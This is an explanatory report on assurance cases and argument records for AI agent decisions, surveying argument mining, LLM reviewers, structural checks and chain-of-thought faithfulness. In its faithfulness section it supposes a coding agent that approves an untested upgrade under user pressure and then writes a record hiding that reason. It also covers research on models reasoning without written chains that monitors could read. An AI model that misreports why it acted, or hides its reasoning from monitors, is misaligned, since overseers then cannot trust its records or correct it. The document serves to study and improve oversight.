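Many safety engineers are sceptical of these numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some proposed methods can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, themselves advise using its final figures only for comparisons, such as finding which doubt most weakens a case. For the upgrade, even if nobody trusted the total, the calculation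 could show that testing refunds would raise confidence more than asking the maintainer again.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A neat diagram can make such a one-sided argument look complete. An AI agent asked to justify an upgrade it has just finished is in much the same position as the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case.

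Assurance 2.0 makes the search for doubts part of the case. A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. The case's authors must refute it, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual risk. In the cyberattack example, the developer has successfully tested its emergency shutdown, and the case includes a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. A defeater records evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. The test result stays in the record but now gives less support to the claim that the shutdown would work.

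Recording a defeater also preserves the doubt after someone has answered it. If the company adds refund tests and they pass, the objection can stay in the file with the new log as its answer. A later reviewer will then know that someone considered refunds, and can reopen the question if the tests change.

There may be too many doubts to investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by their effect on the argument's soundness and on confidence in the top claim, by how likely they are to prove justified, and by the effort needed to resolve them. The missing refund tests would rank high on every criterion, since they would take little effort to write and their results could reverse the decision.

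A list of defeaters can be as biased as the argument it accompanies. An author can fill it with weak objections and refute them all to appear thorough, and a language model could produce such a list in seconds. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws. To make their work visible, the record of each defeater should include the person or program that raised it, who closed it, and why. An auditor could then see if the agent had raised and closed every defeater itself, which would mean that nobody else had yet challenged the case.

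## Whether language models can write and judge argument records

The assurance case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, and drafting a large case by hand can take months (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*). Language models might take over much of this work. They can extract an argument from existing text, generate one to accompany a new answer, or judge one written by a person or another model. Success at any of these tasks can mean four different things.

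| Level | Question | A failure in the library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Can software read the file? | A missing bracket makes the JSON unreadable |
| Conformance | Does it obey the standard's conditions? | RA1, the inference from the test results, has no conclusion |
| Capture | Does it hold the argument that somebody meant? | The refund objection points at "all tests passed" instead of at the inference |
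| Quality | Do the reasons justify the conclusion? | The record is accurate, but the agent relied on tests that skip refunds |

A fixed program can decide whether a file parses and conforms to its format. Judging whether the file captures a text's argument requires understanding the text, and judging whether the argument is good requires knowing facts about tests and payments. A valid file can therefore misstate the text's argument or accurately record a bad one.

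### Extracting an argument from existing text

Researchers call this task argument mining. A system first finds the stretches of text that state claims or premises, called components, and then the relations between them. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of the system's findings that are correct with the share of correct items that it found. The scores below are out of 100.

Gemechu and colleagues tested chains of their xAIF modules on students' persuasive essays, which human annotators had already analysed. They compared the results with those of three systems, by Eger, Bao, Morio and their respective colleagues.

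| System | Components | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A, which looks for textual entailment | 54.85 | 24.76 |
| Pipeline B, which uses a language model trained to classify relations | 56.32 | 32.65 |
| Eger and colleagues | 66.21 | 29.56 |
| Bao and colleagues | 75.94 | 50.08 |
| Morio and colleagues | 76.55 | 54.66 |

Pipeline B scores about 20 points below the best system on components and 22 below on relations, although Gemechu and colleagues write that their pipelines match the state of the art. Their better argument is that none of their modules had been trained on these essays. In a separate comparison with models tested on unfamiliar datasets, one of their pipelines scored 47.37 on relations, against 42.00 for the best earlier model.

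Scores on unfamiliar data are a better indication of how well a system will extract arguments from AI records. A system trained on student essays can learn where students usually put their main claim, but that doesn't help it analyse a test log or a maintainer's release notes. A company that wants to extract arguments from its agents' sessions is unlikely to have thousands of expert-analysed sessions to train on, so its system will be working on unfamiliar material.

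A low F1 score can also reflect disagreement about where a component begins and ends. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* describes a pipeline built on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the pipeline identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Two annotators rated its graphs from 1 to 3, averaging 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for adding nothing the text did not support. On the student essays, however, the same approach scored 33.03 for finding components and 0.41 for linking them.

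Much of this difference comes from the scoring rule, which counts a component only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. If the pipeline merges two sentences that the annotators separated, it loses credit for both and for every link to them. But the rule does not explain the whole difference, because even when the developers supplied the correct components, the pipeline's score for links in the essays rose only to 22.88, while Morio's system had reached 55.72 without that help. On shorter medical abstracts, the pipeline scored 51.51 with the correct components, and Morio's system scored 39.74 without them. The pipeline seems to handle links well in short texts and poorly in long ones, so it may also do poorly on long agent sessions.

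The evidence is thinnest for undercutting attacks, the kind of objection that matters most in the library upgrade. To identify them, the pipeline shows the model each attack it has found alongside the nearby inferences and asks whether the attack really targets one of those inferences. If so, it moves the attack there. The annotators gave these decisions an average of 2.90 out of 3, but only eight of the 42 arguments contained an undercut. The essay and abstract datasets do not test this step. The developers also saw considerable variation when they ran the pipeline more than once, so two extractions from the same agent session could produce different graphs.

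More recent models do well on a simpler task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a passage was for a given topic or thesis, against it or, in one dataset, no argument at all. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, was right 78.0% of the time on the dataset with three options and 91.9% on the one with two. An earlier combination of a small trained model and GPT-4 had scored 68.5% and 89.5%. Asking the question in four wordings and taking a vote typically added 2 to 8 points, which means the answer often depended on the wording.

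Pietroń and colleagues found that the models had trouble with implicit criticism, complex arguments and matching an argument to a specific claim. "The tests never exercise refunds" is implicit criticism because it doesn't mention safety. Even a correct answer of "against" would not record that the criticism targets the inference from the test results.

The field's overall progress is hard to judge. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found that the component tasks differ in name, function and application from one system to the next. Two F1 scores for "relations" may therefore measure different things.

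### Recognising argument schemes

Labelling an inference with one of Walton's schemes is harder than finding the inference, since real speakers rarely argue in textbook form. Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025), in *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*, collected 441 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and labelled them with 24 schemes. One of these, the argument from waste, is in textbook form roughly that we should go on because stopping now would waste the effort we have already put in. A speaker on the programme argued, without mentioning waste, that work remained because of the need to build on past successes.

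To get enough training data, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues used textbook-like arguments written by a model. Ruiz-Dolz reports 1,902 arguments covering 20 schemes in the original set, and 23,771 in a larger set that leaves some premises unstated. At least four of the 24 schemes in the broadcasts therefore have no counterpart in the original set. The test data is also limited, with an average of 18 arguments per scheme, so one mistake changes the accuracy for a typical scheme by more than five points. The rarer schemes have even fewer examples.

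One of the modules that Gemechu and colleagues released avoids part of the problem by assigning only a group of schemes, such as case-based or practical reasoning. This would be too coarse for the library upgrade, because a program has to classify the inference from the maintainer's word as an argument from expert opinion before it can attach the right critical questions.

### Writing a record alongside a new answer

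When a model writes a record for its own answer, there is no earlier text to compare the record with, so the capture question is whether it matches the argument in the answer. Whether the record or the answer reflects what produced the answer is a separate problem. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) built a chat system that provides an argument map with each answer. The map takes one of four forms: a QBAF, a Toulmin map, a Bayesian map or a propositional map, which links logical formulas by named inference rules.

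In automatic mode, the system chooses a form, or none, and explains its choice. A fixed program then parses the map into JSON and calculates the strengths in Bayesian maps and QBAFs. The system handles much more than ArgLLM-App, which is limited to a single yes-or-no claim.

Before the user sees the map, a panel of language models judges it. Each judge casts a single pass-or-fail vote based on a list of criteria: syntax, validity, readability, contrastivity (broadly, whether the map deals with alternatives), completeness and calibration. If a majority fails the map, the model that wrote it receives the judges' comments and tries to repair it. Users choose the level of scrutiny, from no judges to seven judges and up to three repairs. The medium setting has three judges and up to two repairs. If every repair fails, the system still displays the last map, along with the verdicts.

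Nowak and colleagues demonstrate this with a researcher who asks whether to accept a fourth request to review a paper in one month. The system chose a QBAF. Two of the three judges rejected the first draft because its two supporting arguments were not connected to the claim, which left only the attacks. The repaired map gave the claim a strength of 40%. The researcher then raised the confidence of an argument about capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which increased the claim's strength to 52%, and submitted the change with a note. The model accepted the change and dropped an attack that the note had answered. In the new map, the claim's strength was 63%.

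The repair worked, but one judge out of three missed or excused the defect. Finding it did not require a language model. Two nodes had no path to the claim, and a short program that checks the graph's structure would find that every time.

Nowak and colleagues also tested whether writing a map makes answers worse. They turned the judges off and compared each form with an ordinary chain of thought on three sets of questions. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. HLE consists of expert-level academic questions, of which they used only the multiple-choice ones. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

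| Model and questions | Chain of thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag (1,000) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE (563) | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA (682) | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag (1,000) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
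| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE (563) | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA (682) | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

They conclude that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy. This is a fair description of Claude Haiku, whose largest drop was 1.8 points, but DeepSeek did worse with a map in 11 of 15 comparisons. DeepSeek's accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 4.7 points with Toulmin maps and 5.1 with QBAFs. These drops are probably real, because a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about four points for StrategyQA. However, with 30 comparisons, one or two large differences could arise by chance. The same calculation gives about five points for HLE, so Claude Haiku's gain of 3.0 points there with Bayesian maps could easily be luck.

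This may be because some forms suit some questions badly. Whether Aristotle used a laptop depends on when he lived and when people invented laptops. A propositional or Bayesian map can represent that chain of facts, and DeepSeek did about as well with those maps as with none. Building a QBAF means listing reasons for and against, which may lead the model to invent an opposing reason when there is none. Freedman and colleagues saw a similar drop with Argumentative LLMs on claims that took several steps to judge. A QBAF would probably do less harm for the library upgrade, where there are real reasons on both sides.

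This experiment measured only the answers, and a model can answer correctly even when its map contains a false premise or omits an objection. Nowak and colleagues had not yet compared their judges' verdicts with human ratings. They plan to test whether the maps help people find errors.

### Training a model to write arguments

General-purpose models write argument formats from instructions. Another approach is to train a model on the format itself. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes a project that trains a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, to write Argdown, a plain-text language for arguments. Part of the upgrade might look like this in Argdown:

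```
[Safe]: Version 2 is safe to deploy.
  <+ <Tests>: All tests passed.
  <- <Refund>: A user reported a failed refund.
```

The sign `<+` marks a supporter and `<-` an attacker. The training covered fourteen tasks, including marking up a text, drawing a map and rewriting an argument as numbered premises with a logical formula for each. About 40 automatic checks rewarded correct answers by testing whether the syntax was valid, the formulas were well formed, the conclusion followed, every premise was needed, and the map agreed with the numbered version.

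Each check also produced a specific error message, so the model could learn from its failures. In the article's arithmetic example, the model answers both 56 and 65 to "8 × 7", and training teaches it to prefer 56. Training also adds a version of the question that tells the model to mix up the digits, and there the preferred answer is 65. From the two versions, the model learns that 65 is wrong because its digits are mixed up.

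The model could not reconstruct arguments informally until around the fourth of 128 training rounds, or produce valid logical versions until around the twentieth. It never learned to produce a marked-up text and a logical version that agreed with each other.

The developer concluded that the improvement on the tests mostly disappeared in chat. They gave the model a passage arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, with figures such as a 34% fall in reports of assault and battery in one district. The model first replied that the passage contained no argument. After more prompting, it produced premises about bullying and a sense of belonging, left out every crime figure, and still concluded that uniforms deter crime. When asked to close the gap between the premises and the conclusion, it added a premise that a positive school environment is a safer one. The resulting record was readable but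 did not represent the passage's argument.

Rewards that a program can check also leave a loophole. In the article's sample solution, the conclusion follows because one premise is, in effect, that if the other premises hold, so does the conclusion. Adding such a premise, like the supplied premise "if all tests pass, the version is safe", can make an argument pass every logical check without making it any stronger.

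Rewarding a model for correct verdicts creates a different risk, that it will invent reasons for them. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes training a model to write arguments for and against claims already known to be true or false. A second model scores the arguments, a fixed rule calculates the claim's strength, and the first model gets a higher reward when the result is on the correct side of a threshold. An invented reason for a true claim could get the same reward as a genuine one, unless the scoring model gives it a lower score.

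Neither kind of reward measures capture directly. *ReviewScore* (2025), a system for finding mistaken criticisms in peer reviews, checks it separately. A language model reconstructs the reviewer's argument, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it does, another model judges whether the reconstruction is faithful to the original. If either check fails, the first model receives an explanation and tries again. After ten attempts, the system returns the latest version even if it has failed, so anyone who stores the result should also record any failure.

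### Filling in an assurance-case template

Engineers often start an assurance case from a pattern, a template based on earlier successful cases. A GSN pattern might contain the goal "{System} satisfies security requirements", where {System} is a placeholder for the system's name, and specify which goals support which. In 2024, Odu and colleagues rewrote such patterns as lists of predicates, including `Goal`, `Strategy` and `SupportedBy`, and asked two models that are now far behind the best, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, to fill them in.

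The models' cases were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their text matched cases written by experts. When the models had no pattern, the median score never exceeded 0.05. With a pattern, the median ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but only from 0.07 to 0.28 for an instant-messaging server. The low scores without a pattern are weak evidence that those cases were unsound, because a sound case with a different structure would also have scored badly.

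Describing the system in the prompt made a large difference. For a pump that gives patients pain relief, GPT-4o's output had a median similarity in meaning of 0.73 to 0.81 with a description of the pump and 0.27 to 0.37 without one. Without the description, the model could reproduce the argument's structure but little of its content. An agent that writes an assurance case from a template without reading the test logs would have the same problem.

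In many of the errors, the models did not follow the notation. Without a pattern, they invented element types that GSN does not have, such as "Inference", and used the same letter for strategies and solutions. With a pattern, they misread symbols such as "0..*", which means any number of copies, and sometimes produced the same goal several times. Odu and colleagues recommend that models draft the arguments and experts complete them.

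### Checks that need no model

An ordinary program can find several of the faults described so far. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* proposes that such programs check every record first, and that language models review only what the programs cannot decide. The checks in the following table all apply to the library upgrade.

| Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| Required fields | The report of the failed refund has no source |
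| Unique identifiers | Two different claims are both called I4 |
| Working links | The refund objection points at a node that does not exist |
| Shape of the graph | An inference has no conclusion, or a claim supports itself through a loop |
| Permitted values | The field for the argument scheme contains "undercutter", which is not a scheme |
| Matching quotations | The record attributes words to the maintainer that appear nowhere in the release notes |
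| Deductive validity | A step labelled as deductive does not follow from its premises |
| Acceptability | The record presents version 2 as safe, but the attacks leave the question undecided |

A program can check only what the format specifies. In one of the paper's experiments, a model wrote graphs in a format that gave fixed lists of values for three fields. The model used only listed values in those fields across 576 statements and 385 arguments. For the argument scheme, the format called for one of Walton's schemes but accepted any text, and 24 of 112 graphs contained values that were not schemes. The model had filled one such field with a type of attack and another with a type of diagram. A fixed list would have let a program reject all of these values, but the program could not have determined whether a permitted label was the right one.

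Acceptability is a special case because an undecided or defeated claim may be an honest result. The paper therefore proposes flagging records with such claims for review and blocking only those that a solver cannot evaluate. This part of the proposal is untested.

### Models as reviewers

The same paper measured how well a language model does the program's job. It used human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts and introduced one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a broken link or a loop. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed each graph three times.

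The model found every duplicate, every broken link and 97% of the loops. It found 96% of the missing fields in at least one of the three attempts. But it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it gave different verdicts on identical requests for 6.2% of the correct graphs. The program made none of these errors and took about a thousandth of a second per graph, while the model took nearly three seconds.

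When few records are defective, a false-alarm rate of one in ten can make most of a reviewer's objections mistaken. If 50 of 1,000 records had a structural defect, a reviewer with these rates would catch about 49 of them but also object to about 93 good records, so roughly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. People who receive that many false alarms tend to stop reading the objections.

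The model also made these mistakes more often when the graph contained an exception, a premise that blocks an argument when it holds. It objected to 13.8% of correct graphs with exceptions and 5.6% of those without, and sometimes treated the exception as support for the argument. These exceptions represented undercutting attacks in the original annotations. The refund objection is also an undercutting attack, so the model would be more likely than usual to misjudge a correct record of the upgrade.

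Assurance cases are larger, and reviewing them takes more than structural checks. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four GSN cases that experts had written. They used four criteria from the GSN standard:

- whether a reader can follow how the evidence supports the main claim,
- whether the structure is well formed,
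- whether the wording is complete and unambiguous,
- whether the argument withstands criticism.

Some prompts described only the criterion. Others also broke the review into steps and gave the model a notation for its findings, such as `Issue(E, D)` for an element and its description, and `Suggest(…)` for a proposed repair. Yu and colleagues call these predicate-based rules. They organise the model's prose, but no program executes or enforces them, and the models sometimes didn't follow them.

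Five repetitions of every combination produced 960 reviews. No case had an agreed list of flaws, so an assessor with expertise in assurance rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). "Coherence" here means freedom from invented or false statements. The table gives averages over the four criteria, first for the plain prompt and then for the prompt with steps, notation and an example review.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
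|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

The structured prompt made the reviews seem far more informative, but it made them only slightly more accurate, and GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change. A tidy list of issues, descriptions and suggestions can look like a careful review even when the issues don't exist. This is a good reason to measure the accuracy of reviews separately from how thorough they appear.

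The safety case for the pain-relief pump uses the identifier G3 for two goals, one about overdosing and one about underdosing. Gemini reported that neither goal had supporting evidence, although one did. None of the models consistently found all the duplicate identifiers or all the goals marked as undeveloped, although a program could have listed both. The models also criticised cases for relying on outside documents that the models had not received.

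Gemini 3.7 Flash later found every planted duplicate, but in graphs of three to ten nodes, whereas the cases Yu and colleagues used had at least 24 elements. Newer models are surely better reviewers than these four, but the two experiments cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the size of the graphs.

Yu and colleagues also had the models rate each case. The average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 means perfect. But the models' agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). This measure counts a 2 and a 3 as full disagreement, so it somewhat overstates the disagreement. Even so, one model's rating of a case did little to predict another's.

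Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. Graydon and Lehman are more cautious. According to their summary, their 2025 critical review found that researchers had not yet established whether language models can do assurance work at all. If a model is an unreliable reviewer, engineers may trust it too much, or spend the time they saved sorting its real findings from its false ones.

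### Asking critical questions

A reviewer that cannot tell whether an argument is good may still be useful if it asks the right question. Ruiz-Dolz (2024) notes that failure to answer a scheme's critical questions can be a sign of a fallacy. Each scheme has a standard list of these questions, so an auditor can see at once if one is missing, but the questions are generic.

A language model can write questions for the particular case, and could ask whether the tests cover refunds, but it may also write questions that would fit any argument. In one of the better reviews that Yu and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-R1 challenged the safety case for part of a self-driving car. It wrote that if the operational test logs did not cover both design and operation, they might not support the two claims that relied on them. DeepSeek-R1 identified the right evidence and claims but did not identify anything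 missing from the logs, so someone would still have to check them.

The corresponding challenge to the upgrade would be "if the tests are not comprehensive, they may not show that version 2 is safe", which applies to any test suite. To ask specifically about refunds, the model needs to compare the library's functions with those the tests call. A format can require this by giving each question a field for the fact that prompted it, so that a reviewer can tell a specific doubt from a generic one.

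### When the judges make the same mistake

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges overlooks a flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority overlooks it 2.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same records, the figure stays at 10%, and the unanimous vote makes the result look more certain than it is.

There is some evidence that models' errors overlap. Pietroń and colleagues found failures that the models shared, including the difficulty with implicit criticism. All four models that Yu and colleagues tested missed duplicates and undeveloped goals. In the Glassbox demonstration, the writer was Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of the judges was Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model in the same series. The other judges came from different companies, which should reduce the overlap. But Glassbox asks its judges to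 assess calibration, among other things, and one of them was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did very badly in the confidence test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

The single vote adds to the problem because a Glassbox judge who finds a map valid and readable but missing an important objection has to choose between pass and fail, and readability counts towards a pass. A record would be more useful if it kept separate verdicts on conformance, capture and quality, each with the name of the model or program that gave it. A reader could then see that a program had confirmed the structure of the upgrade record, but only a language model had judged it complete.

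Companies can also measure their judges with the method from the planted-defect experiment, although that experiment's four defects were all structural. For the upgrade, the most informative test would be to delete the refund objection and its conflict node from a complete record, give a judge access to the tests and the library, and count how often it reports that the objection is missing. The deletion would leave no empty field or broken link, so a program that checks only the record would not detect it.

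## Faithfulness: whether the record shows what produced the answer

An argument record can pass every check described so far and still misrepresent why an agent decided as it did. Suppose a user tells the coding agent that customers are waiting and that another delay would be unacceptable. The agent approves version 2 because of this pressure, when it would otherwise have waited until somebody tested refunds. It then writes a well-formed graph with two premises: company policy permits any version that passes the tests, and all tests passed. The policy and the test log are real, and it follows from the premises that policy permits version 2, but the graph leaves out the user's message that led the agent to approve it.

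Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the output. For a language model, that means its process for answering the question (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). A record can be valid, true and plausible without being faithful. It can also be a faithful record of bad reasoning, as it would be if a second agent approved version 2 because its version number is even and recorded exactly that reason.

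| Property | Question | Agent under pressure | Agent that likes even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Yes | No |
| Truth | Are the premises true? | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility | Would a reader find the reasons convincing? | Yes | No |
| Faithfulness | Did these reasons produce the approval? | No | Yes |

A reviewer can immediately reject the second agent's reason and correct the agent. The first agent's record is more dangerous because it suggests that the agent would refuse a version that failed its tests, although an insistent user might get that version approved too.

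Faithfulness comes in degrees because a decision can have several causes. If the agent would have refused a failing version no matter how hard the user pressed, then the test results helped produce the approval, and the graph is incomplete rather than made up.

### Evidence from chains of thought

Most of the evidence concerns chains of thought, which agents often draw on when they write a record. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could use a chain of thought to rationalise answers they had taken from superficial cues in the prompt, as recounted in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). Lanham and colleagues altered the chain itself, for example by adding mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models gave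 less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. The models in both studies are now far out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

The hint test developed from the first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again, with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, which they pick at random from those the model did not choose.
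3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. They check whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Only the hint differs between the two questions, so it probably caused the switch, although a model whose answers vary slightly from run to run will sometimes switch by chance.

Results for reasoning models, which write a long chain before they answer, depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a test in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason this way, but the test used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate could not describe this model, and a reviewer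 who tested it only with harmful hints would have thought its chains almost completely faithful. The omissions would also be hard to notice in ordinary use, because a helpful hint leads to a correct answer that nobody has reason to question.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint, and can name a hint that had no influence, so searching the text for the hint can mislead. For instance, the user's pressure might have led the agent to reread the release policy and find a clause that did settle the matter. The graph would then contain the reason that decided the case and omit only what prompted the search. This criticism of the scoring is fair, but it doesn't help the agent in the original example, which would have refused without the pressure.

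More recent work examines how much of a model's reasoning is written down. It mostly measures monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify what a model is doing, including whether it is about to cause harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their own chains as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a written chain and how well they can control the chain's contents. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a written chain, as do models with certain architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the chain. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but their conclusion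 is less optimistic than the March paper's: more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, came to a similar view in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of the institute's tests had models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. An engineer might take ten minutes to notice that a test suite skips refunds. Skill at mathematics may not carry over to software, but an agent could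 plausibly weigh the whole upgrade without writing down any of its reasoning.

The trend may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and it made the chain more relevant to the answer in other models. But the reward is based on mutual information, which is symmetrical, so a chain that states a decision the model has already made can be as informative about the output as a chain that produced it. For an argument record, such training would do more to make reasons and answers consistent than to show which came first.

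### "Faithful by construction"

Some developers avoid the problem by not letting the model give the verdict. Dejl and colleagues call the graphs in ArgEval and Argumentative LLMs "faithful by construction", in contrast to a chain of thought.

1. The verdict depends only on the graph, meaning its arguments, attacks, supports and base scores.
2. The rule that turns the graph into a verdict is known, and anyone can run it.
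3. An explanation that contains everything the verdict depends on, together with the rule, reflects what produced the verdict.

It follows that the graph is a faithful explanation of the verdict. The first premise holds for both systems because a program applies DF-QuAD and the model cannot change the result afterwards. It does not hold for a coding agent that decides first and draws its graph later, or for Glassbox, where the model writes a prose answer alongside a map of its stated reasoning.

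When the premises hold, a program can also work out exactly how much each argument mattered. *ARGORA* (2026) removes the link from one argument to the next, keeps every base score and the rule unchanged, and recalculates the result. For the first DF-QuAD example, in which version 2 scored 0.61, the method gives these results.

| Link removed | Score for "version 2 is safe" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
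| Test results | 0.45 |
| Maintainer's statement | 0.55 |
| Failed refund | 0.96 |

Removing the failed refund changes the score most, but only removing the test results takes it below a threshold of 0.5. Both effects are certain, and reading a chain of thought can't establish effects with that certainty.

The objection is that a language model chose the arguments and the scores by a process nobody can see. Under pressure from the user, it might score the failed refund at 0.3 instead of 0.7, which raises the result from 0.61 to 0.81, or leave it out, which raises the result to 0.96. The graph would show how 0.81 follows from 0.3, but not why the model chose 0.3. The model could even choose approval first and then pick scores that produce it. The earlier results for Argumentative LLMs support this worry, since their accuracy depended mostly on a starting score for which the graph records no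 reason.

"Faithful" therefore describes only the last stage of the process, where the rule produces a verdict from the given arguments, links and scores. Nothing outside the graph influences the result once the graph is complete, and anyone can calculate what verdict a different score would have produced. But most of the judgement happens before that stage, and the record does not establish why the model chose these arguments and scores, what it left out, or whether it would build the same graph for a more patient user.

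ArgEval is in a better position than Argumentative LLMs here, mainly because its general graphs exist before any particular case arrives. A user who presses for approval cannot change the arguments or scores in those graphs. The pressure could still affect the facts that the model extracts from the case, such as whether the tests cover refunds, but a reviewer can check those facts against the files. Fixing the reasons in advance therefore limits the effect of a hidden motive, even if it does not reveal the motive.

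### Changing the record and asking again

To test the earlier stages, a reviewer has to run the model again. The reviewer could take the pressured agent's graph, change "all tests passed" to "three tests failed", and have the agent make its decision from the altered graph. If it still approves version 2, the test results probably did not determine its decision. In ARGORA's calculation, by contrast, the rule must respond to every relevant change because somebody programmed it to.

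*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses this kind of test on structured records. Researchers edit or correct the record that a model is supposed to base its answer on, then insert the new version as if the model had just written it. The model then produces only the final grade, verdict or tool call. The instructions vary in how strongly they tell the model to follow the record, and the strongest version tells it to treat the record as the ultimate truth and prefer it to common sense. A model that changes its answer under that instruction has shown that it can obey a record, but an auditor would want to know whether it does so under the agent's ordinary instructions.

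*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to write their reasoning as a graph that a computer can execute. Each node is either a number or an operation on earlier nodes. Normally a program executes the graph to get the answer, so the answer is faithful to the graph by construction. For the faithfulness experiments, the models also had to state an answer themselves. The researchers compared this answer with the graph's result before and after editing the graph.

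They conclude that the models tended to derive their answers from the graphs, but the evidence is mixed. Training had directly rewarded agreement between the stated answer and the graph, so agreement on an unedited graph shows little about how the model reached its answer. On GSM8k+, a set of school arithmetic problems, a strict version of their faithfulness score was 0. These problems redefine addition and the other operations, and the graph does not store intermediate results, so a model would have to do several unfamiliar calculations without recording the results. The zero may therefore reflect poor arithmetic as much as a failure to use the graph, and a behavioural test cannot easily separate the two.

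Forcing reasoning into such a graph also lowers accuracy on some tasks. On competition mathematics, average accuracy was 19% with graphs and 61% with ordinary reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning. Senatorov and colleagues found signs that the models had seen many of the competition problems before, which makes this comparison less reliable, but the 42-point gap suggests that much of the reasoning did not fit the format. On iGSM, a set of generated arithmetic problems, graphs did better, with an average accuracy of 59% compared with 32%.

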